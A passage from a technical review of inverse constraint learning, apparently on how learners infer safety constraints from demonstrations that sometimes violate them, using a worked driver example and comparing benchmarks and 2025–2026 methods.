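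On compliant data, the biggest improvement came from adding a term that penalises the cost assigned to demonstrated states. Hugessen and colleagues justify this term by assuming that experts never violate the constraint. When experts violate it, the term pulls the learned cost of the violation towards zero. In the driver example, with $\beta=1$, the paper's weight of 0.1 and each trip treated as a single step, the term lowers the learned penalty from 3.73 to 3.13 and raises the agent's crossing rate from 15% to 24%. Hugessen and colleagues ran only the complete method on the violating data, so their results don't show whether the term did harm there.

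### Random actions as a model of mistakes

Random actions resemble lapses because they don't depend on what the demonstrator would gain or lose by violating the constraint. The benchmark has no demonstrators who violate the constraint more often when they would gain more by doing so, so its ranking may not apply to such demonstrators.

In the cart-pole task, such demonstrators would have little reason to break the constraint anyway. The cart earns 0.1 per step at position zero or to the right of it. The reward rises to 1 at position −0.01 and stays at 1 further left, while the forbidden region starts at −0.015. Entering that region therefore earns nothing extra, although it gives the cart a wider band in which to balance.

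Random actions also make the expert clumsier even where it breaks no rule. Demonstration sets with more violations are therefore probably worse in other ways too, which may explain some of the damage to the learned policies. Liu and colleagues didn't include a comparison set of equally clumsy demonstrations that broke no rules.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because they count trajectories, while the methods learn from individual steps. The same figure of 80% can therefore describe very different tests of a method. If violations were isolated steps scattered at random, a violation rate of only 0.16% of steps would put at least one violation in 80% of the 1,000-step trajectories. If the robot instead spent half of each violating trajectory in the forbidden region, 40% of all steps would be violations.

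The demonstrators' rare entries were always into a forbidden region, so a learner that treated every rare event as an error would have done well. Tests need to include some rare entries into permitted regions to expose this shortcut.

Liu and colleagues suggest that future work model experts who follow a constraint only with a certain probability, which is close to the lapse model.

### Scoring the policy instead of the constraint

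The benchmark's two measures, violation rate and feasible reward, both score the policy trained under the learned constraint, an approach Liu and colleagues took from Anwar and colleagues. Feasible reward stops counting at the first violation, so when one measure gets worse, the other often does too. For example, a robot that earns reward steadily but enters the forbidden region a tenth of the way through a run loses 90% of the feasible reward it would have earned without the violation.

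A learned policy can also perform well even when the learned constraint is wrong. Liu and colleagues compared learned constraints with the true ones on four small grids, using compliant demonstrations. All the methods except the adversarial one learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but their learned constraints differed greatly from the true ones and usually forbade too much. These false prohibitions could affect an agent with a different starting point or goal. Similarly, if a violating demonstration caused the learned constraint to allow something it should forbid, the error could go unnoticed until a new task gave the agent a reason to exploit it.

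A policy can violate a constraint even when the constraint was inferred correctly. Liu and colleagues warn that their way of training policies doesn't guarantee that a policy obeys the constraint it is trained under. Some of the violations in the benchmark may therefore come from policy training, and a better model of the demonstrator would not prevent those.

Runs that start from recordings of real people can also violate a constraint before the policy acts. When Liu and colleagues tried a speed limit of 35 m/s in their highway task, many runs were already above it at the start, because their initial speeds came from recorded drivers on German motorways without a speed limit. These runs counted as violations whatever the policy did next. The researchers settled on a limit of 40 m/s instead.

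### Methods from 2026

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, introduce SafeQIL, which learns to act safely without inferring an explicit constraint. A discriminator estimates how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the method adds a penalty and caps the estimated value of every action at the value of a similar demonstrated state. This is meant to stop the agent from pursuing large rewards where it has no evidence of safety.

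They recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, with people steering by keyboard. The demonstrators' safety cost was zero in every task, so there were no violations whose share the researchers could vary. The results do show how far learners go wrong when demonstrators always comply. This table gives the average safety cost, with the average reward in brackets:

| Task | SafeQIL | Variational ICRL | Agent trained without constraints | People |
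|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 34 (5.3) | 63 (21.9) | 49 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circling within boundaries | 29 (27.1) | 5 (26.3) | 392 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Pressing buttons | 70 (−3.8) | 35 (−14.1) | 299 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
| Pushing an object | 57 (−0.6) | 56 (−9.1) | 245 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

A learner came close to the people on both measures only on the circling task. On the first task, variational ICRL had a higher safety cost than an agent that knew nothing about constraints. Anyone who tests these methods on violating demonstrations has to account for such failures before attributing poor results to the violations.

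SafeQIL would probably learn to repeat a demonstrator's violations. It trains on every demonstrated step with the full task reward and doesn't use the discriminator to discount any. From the driver's three crossings, it would learn that crossing earns 2 units more.

*OSIL* (2026), a method for learning safe behaviour from fixed recordings, also receives trajectories labelled as non-preferred. In a circling task with between 5 and 50 of these trajectories, performance gradually falls as their number decreases. The labels identify which recordings the learner should avoid imitating, so it doesn't have to work out whether a violation was an error. Zhang and colleagues assume from the outset that the experts are compliant.

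### An experiment that could decide

To test the competing views, an experimenter needs a known constraint, at least two kinds of error and several different gains from violating the constraint. In the driver example, the experimenter could forbid crossing the marked strip and simulate 200 trips at each of three gains. One driver makes Boltzmann-rational errors, with $\beta=1$ and a penalty of 5. The other forgets the rule on 12.9% of trips, a rate chosen so that both drivers cross equally often overall.

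| Gain from crossing | Crossing rate with Boltzmann errors | Crossing rate with lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 12.7% |
| All trips | 11.1% | 11.1% |

In the benchmark's terms, both sets of recordings have violations in 11% of trajectories. A learner that fixes $\beta$ at 1 and fits only the penalty learns a penalty of 5 from each set, because its estimate depends only on the total number of crossings.

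The difference appears on a new journey with a gain of 8. This learner predicts that both drivers would cross on 95% of trips. That is right for the first driver, but the second would cross on only 13%. A learner that also fits $\beta$ estimates a $\beta$ of about 0.1 and a penalty of about 23 from the second driver's trips, and predicts crossings on 18% of trips, which is closer. A learner with the lapse model predicts the second driver well but badly underestimates how often the first would cross. Methods that permit every demonstrated state would treat the strip as allowed after seeing either driver. Adding ice to some journeys would show whether methods that model random dynamics confuse the effects of ice with lapses.

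The experiment also needs a second strip that is permitted but makes the journey 3 units worse. A driver with $\beta=1$ crosses it on 4.7% of trips, as often as the first driver crosses the forbidden strip when the gain is 2. A learner that treats rare behaviour as forbidden would classify both strips as forbidden. To separate violations from general clumsiness, the experimenter can add recordings in which the driver acts randomly only where this can't lead onto a forbidden strip.

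An experimenter who knows the true constraint can score the inferred one directly. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), which infers the physical limits of a robot's partner, uses the normalised Hamming distance, the fraction of entries on which the inferred and true constraints differ. For a pair of mobile robot arms, the error fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight. This single number isn't enough when demonstrations contain violations, because if only 5% of a map is forbidden, a learner that permits everything has an error of just 0.05. Experimenters should report separately how much forbidden area the learner permits and how much permitted area it forbids.

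The score also depends on which map the learned constraint is compared against. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that methods of this kind recover the states from which a violation is inevitable, which can be a larger set than the states the constraint forbids. Suppose a car approaches the strip at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and has no room to steer away. It needs 10 metres to stop, so a careful demonstrator never comes closer than that at that speed. A learner is right to forbid being closer than 10 metres at that speed, but a comparison with the strip alone would count those states as false bans. Scoring against both sets avoids this.

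Simulated drivers can show which methods cope with which errors, but finding out which errors people make requires human drivers. Volunteers could steer a simulated car by keyboard, after some are told that the strip is forbidden and others that it is open. Payments could vary the gain from crossing it from trip to trip. How strongly the first group's crossing rate responds to the payment would show whether the penalty model or the lapse model describes them better. Existing recordings may already contain some of this variation in gain. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers shared constraints from experts who pursue different objectives, and the same short cut is worth more to some such experts than to others.

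## What further evidence helps, and how cautious the learner should be

The simplest way to find out whether the marked strip is forbidden is to ask someone who knows. That works for one strip of road, but people find it hard to state many of the rules they follow, and the learner may not know what to ask. People can often still sort recordings into better and worse ones, pick out a few bad ones, or make another journey on request. These add information that the driver's twenty trips don't contain, but its reliability depends on the people who supply it.

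### Ranking the recordings

In the method of Papadimitriou and Brown, a person sorts recordings into groups from best to worst, which takes less work than comparing them pair by pair. The learner then treats every recording in a better group as preferred to every recording in a worse one. In one experiment, three groups of 60 recordings produced 10,800 comparisons. If $\tau_i$ is in a better group than $\tau_j$, the likelihood of that comparison is

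$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar R(\tau_i)-m}}{e^{\beta\bar R(\tau_i)-m}+e^{\beta\bar R(\tau_j)}},$$

where $\bar R$ is a recording's average reward per step after subtracting the proposed penalties, and $m$ is a margin for that pair of groups. With $m=0$, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices. That model records which of two trips is better but not by how much, so it tends to give serious and minor violations similar penalties.

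The margin corrects this. If each of the driver's trips counts as one step, with $\beta=1$ and a penalty of 5, a long trip is worth 0 and a crossing −3. Without a margin, the model already gives the long trip a 95% probability of ranking higher, so a larger penalty would barely improve the fit. With a margin of 4, that probability drops to 27%, and the penalty has to rise to 9 to bring it back to 95%. The person says roughly how the gaps between groups compare, for example that "very bad" is four times as far from "bad" as "bad" is from "good", and the method tunes each margin $m$ until the groups' average rewards fit that description.

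In a simulated navigation task with one penalty of 10 and another of 100, the method identified both constraints even without margins, and tuning the margins brought the penalties closer to their true values. In two robot tasks with a single boundary, it located the boundary with mean squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20, compared with 70 and 103 for the method of Gaurav and colleagues. Their method took about six hours and this one took less than an hour, because it doesn't have to solve a planning problem for every proposed constraint.

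However, the comparison was uneven. The ranking method had 200 recordings correctly sorted into 100 good and 100 bad, while the other method had 200 that it treated as good, although some broke the constraint. Those violations probably don't explain the other method's large errors, because violations should make a learner too permissive, and this method was far too strict. It placed the boundary close to where the robots started.

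Sorting the driver's three crossings below the seventeen long trips gives 51 comparisons. With no margin, each adds 2.08 nats in favour of a ban, or 106 nats in all. Occasional sorting mistakes do little harm. If one crossing ends up in the good group, 34 comparisons still favour the ban and the other two are uninformative. But if the person sorting is wrong about the markings, all 51 comparisons are wrong, so someone who is right about such rules 99% of the time supplies at most 4.6 nats, however many recordings they sort. The learner also has to assume that the person ranks trips by whether the driver obeyed the rule, since a passenger who hates the noise of the strip would produce the same ranking.

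### A few labelled bad examples

*OSIL* needs less supervision. Someone labels only a small number of recordings that do the task well but badly violate the constraint. The unlabelled recordings must also show the task done well, but may contain violations of any size. The learner needs no rewards. It trains a cost model so that labelled recordings tend to have a higher total cost than unlabelled ones, using the Bradley-Terry formula with costs in place of rewards. The policy then imitates the unlabelled recordings while avoiding actions that the model predicts will lead to high costs later. *SafeMIL* (2025) also starts from a few bad examples and many unlabelled recordings.

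Some unlabelled recordings are as bad as the labelled ones, so many of the comparisons are wrong. The method relies on the labelled recordings being worse on average, which they were in the experiments because the researchers drew them from the 30% of recordings with the highest true cost. On six simulated tasks, the resulting policies were about as safe as one trained with the true rewards and costs, although on two of the navigation tasks the learned costs led to lower reward than the true costs did.

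Random labelling errors weaken the method gradually. In the circling task, the labelled recordings had an average cost of 248 and the unlabelled ones 130. Replacing a fifth of the labelled recordings with random unlabelled ones would lower the first average to about 224, and replacing half would lower it to 189. Both averages are still above 130, so the errors narrow the gap between the two groups without reversing it. In the experiment, *OSIL* still beat the alternatives when a fifth of the labels were wrong, and its performance declined as the share rose to a half.

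Errors that follow a pattern are more serious. When the researchers filled the labelled set with recordings that both broke the constraint and did the task badly, neither *OSIL* nor any of the alternatives learned a safe policy. There are many ways to do a task badly, and a small set of examples can't show which fault in a recording the labeller objected to. In the driving example, a labeller who marks down every slow or clumsy trip would teach the learner little about the strip. The learner may also fail to penalize a violation that nobody labels.

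### Choosing which trips to record

A learner can also request demonstrations where it is most uncertain. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, do this with the Gaussian-process method of Chou, Wang and Berenson. Their learner repeats four steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to the points where demonstrators seem to have touched the constraint's boundary.
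2. Draw several plausible constraints from it.
3. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the Gaussian process is least certain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them should press against that point, and request a demonstration.

Compared with choosing starts and goals at random, this method reduced the share of misclassified points from 0.9–5.1% to less than 0.5% for three obstacles in a simple vehicle simulation. For a simulated quadrotor, the share fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. Most of the improvement was near the obstacles' edges, which random trips often miss. The method also recovered an obstacle more accurately on a real robot arm with seven joints.

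Qiu and colleagues assume that every demonstration obeys the constraint and is locally optimal. If one fails either condition, their way of choosing demonstrations may make the damage worse, because a requested trip goes where there are few other recordings to contradict it. Repeating each request helps against lapses. If a driver forgets the rule on 5% of trips, the chance of forgetting it on at least two out of three is only 0.7%. Repetition doesn't help if the driver never knew the rule.

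In the driver's case, the gain from crossing is the most useful thing to choose. When the second journey had a gain of 4, it took between 12 and 19 recorded trips, on average, to tell Boltzmann errors from lapses at odds of 20 to 1. With a gain of 8, the driver would cross on 95% of trips under Boltzmann errors and 5% under lapses, so a single trip gives odds of about 18 to 1 for Boltzmann errors if the driver crosses and 20 to 1 for lapses if not. Such a trip is much weaker evidence about whether crossing is permitted, since a Boltzmann-rational driver would probably cross either way.

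Asking for a high-gain trip also tempts the demonstrator to break the constraint. If the strip is a railway line, that evidence should be collected only in a simulator. Even requests that look harmless can lead into forbidden places. For example, Qiu and colleagues' learner accepts a start or goal with an estimated 55% chance of being safe, and some starting points with a 30% chance. A person who knows the constraint could refuse a request, and the learner should record the refusal because it is better evidence of a ban than most demonstrations.

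### Many tasks with one constraint

Extra tasks mostly help with the opposite mistake, forbidding what is permitted. Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze where a simulated robot could pass through the walls but was penalized for it. A learner that saw demonstrations of one route inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks in the maze. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them didn't work either. When the learner had to find a single constraint for all ten tasks, it approximately recovered the walls. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on this approach to learn functions that a controller can use to keep a system out of unsafe states.

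Kim and colleagues prove that a constraint can be identified exactly, but their proof requires as many sufficiently different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, which would be 648 for a grid of 81 cells with eight moves. They therefore also prove a weaker result for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the observed ones. A moderate number of observed tasks is enough for the learned policies to be, on average, nearly as safe and successful as the experts on these new tasks.

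Matching the experts' safety is a weak guarantee when the experts break the rule. The single-task version of the method sets the violation budget at the expert's own level, so an agent trained on the driver's trips could cross on 15% of its own trips. Kim and colleagues tested that version on experts with random noise added to their actions. It didn't recover the true constraint exactly, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy experts and was just as safe.

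The multi-task version is less tolerant of violations because it is limited to constraints that the demonstrators on every task satisfy with a budget of zero. If costs can't be negative, one crossing on one journey excludes the ban on the strip, and every extra task is another chance for that to happen.

### When to permit a doubtful action

Further evidence rarely brings the probability that the strip is permitted to exactly 0 or 1, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Suppose using the strip gains 2 units if it is permitted and costs 50 if it is forbidden, while the long route gains nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the strip is permitted, using it is better on average when

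$$2p>50(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{50}{52}\approx 0.96 .$$

The threshold would be 0.71 if the harm were 5 and 0.9996 if it were 5,000. In the original example, a designer who judges by the average of the worst quarter of outcomes (conditional value at risk) would require 0.99 instead of 0.96.

If the learner starts from even odds, with $\beta=1$ and a penalty of 5, one recorded crossing raises $p$ to 0.95, just below the threshold, and a second raises it well above the threshold. The seventeen long trips outweigh the three crossings, so the learner should forbid the strip, even if $\beta$ is 0.01 and the trips leave $p$ at about 0.41. When the harm is this large, a learner can often make the right decision without knowing exactly how reliable the driver is.

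The same calculation gives the value of asking someone who knows the rule. At $p=0.9$, the learner should avoid the strip if it can't ask, and so gains nothing. If it can ask, it will use the strip in the 90% of cases where this is permitted, for an average gain of 1.8 units. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the loss from asking is less than 1.8 units for one trip, or 180 units for a hundred trips. The answer is most valuable when $p$ is close to the threshold and adds little when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

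A high threshold doesn't protect the learner when the model behind $p$ is wrong. For the railway line, the penalty model with $w=20$ gave odds of nearly 40 million to 1 that crossing is permitted after only three absent-minded crossings, which passes any threshold a designer is likely to set. A better precaution is to give some probability to other explanations. Suppose the learner assumes that, if there is a ban, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the driver follows the lapse model with a 5% lapse rate. The same twenty trips then favour a ban by 19.5 nats, because lapses explain the crossings much better than a 20-unit penalty does. This small allowance for lapses matters more here than raising the threshold from 0.96 to 0.9999.

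### Constraints at a chosen confidence

Subramanian and colleagues' method, confidence-aware ICRL, lets the user set a probability, such as 90%, with which the method aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one. They interpret a trajectory's feasibility score as the share of people who would judge it safe. Like variational ICRL, the method represents uncertainty about that share with a Beta distribution, but it uses a low quantile as the score. At 90% confidence, this is the 10th percentile, which the true share exceeds with probability 0.9.

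The network obtains the distribution by comparing a trajectory with each demonstration. Each comparison adds a fraction of a count to "feasible" and a fraction to "infeasible". The score at 90% confidence is 0.69 with counts of 9 and 1, and rises to 0.85 with 90 and 10, so more data in the same proportions allow a looser constraint at the same confidence.

This also lets the user tell when there is too little data. The user sets a confidence level and a reward that the final policy must reach. With few demonstrations, the constraint has to be very strict to meet the confidence level, so the policy earns little reward. If it earns less than the target, the demonstrations are insufficient, and the user can collect more or accept a lower confidence level.

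In tests on five simulated robots at 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% for every robot except the pole on a cart. For a two-legged walker at 80% confidence, it fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations led to higher reward. Raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. The method also did better than four earlier ones on two highway-driving tasks.

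These results are encouraging, but they don't directly test the stated confidence. A policy can behave well even when the learned constraint is wrong, so violating the true constraint in fewer than 30% of runs doesn't show a 70% chance that the learned constraint is strict enough. A direct test would be to learn the constraint many times, each time from fresh demonstrations, and count how often the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one.

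The guarantee no longer holds when some demonstrations violate the constraint. Subramanian and colleagues list their assumption that experts are infallible as a limitation, and for the robot tasks they kept only demonstrations that obeyed the constraint. The network also treats every demonstration as feasible, so a new crossing resembles three trips that the network classifies as safe.

Raising the confidence level may not help, because training adjusts the low quantile itself until it fits the demonstrations. In the driver example with $\beta=1$, the best-fitting score for a crossing was 0.024. A sufficiently flexible network would reach that score at either 50% or 90% confidence by learning a different Beta distribution in each case. The confidence level has a clear effect only where it limits how high the score can go. If each demonstration adds at most one count, the highest possible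 score at 90% confidence is 0.90 with 20 demonstrations and 0.99 with 200, both far above 0.024.

The test for sufficient data can favour a learner that has inferred the wrong constraints. Suppose the strip is forbidden and the user requires an average gain of 1.5 units per trip. A learner that correctly infers the ban earns nothing and reports that it needs more data, while one that mistakes the three crossings for permission earns 2 units per trip and reports that it has enough. Anyone using the test on imperfect demonstrations should therefore also check how the policy earns its reward.

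### How strict the default should be

When the learner can't find out from the demonstrations or from anyone else whether an action is permitted, it needs a default. The case for a strict default is that wrongly permitting an action can do much more harm than wrongly forbidding it. In the example, one wrongly permitted crossing cancels the gains from 25 correctly permitted ones. People can also relax a strict rule later, whereas some harms are permanent. A strict default is especially attractive when the demonstrations already cover everything the agent needs to do, as with a robot that repeats one movement in a factory.

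Such a default, taken to its limit, permits only what the learner has seen. Kim and colleagues discuss a method of this kind by Lindner and colleagues, which restricts the learner to mixtures of demonstrated safe behaviour. The method has the advantage of not needing to know the rewards, but Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to repeating old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. The method also assumes that all the demonstrated behaviour is safe, so the agent can still cross the strip because the driver crossed it.

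Small amounts of excess caution also add up. Suppose a task requires ten different steps, all permitted, and the learner wrongly forbids each with probability 5%. If the mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one step is forbidden and the agent can't finish. An operator whose robot keeps failing may switch off the learned constraint, which removes the correct prohibitions along with the false ones.

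Strictness can be dangerous when the agent is already somewhere unsafe. An agent on the strip has to cross part of it to leave, and a rule against every unfamiliar action may forbid the way back. Partly for this reason, Papadopoulos and Vouros designed SafeQIL to lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions instead of forbidding them, so that the agent can find the ones that return it to safety. The high safety costs in their experiments show that it doesn't yet do this reliably.

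Comparing gains with harms handles emergencies more flexibly than a fixed default. If crossing the strip would gain 500 units by avoiding a collision, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.09, and the agent should cross unless it is almost certain that crossing is forbidden. But the same formula lets any large enough reward justify crossing, even a reward that a designer set carelessly. A designer can limit this by letting the threshold fall only for some kinds of gain, such as avoided injuries, and not for time saved.
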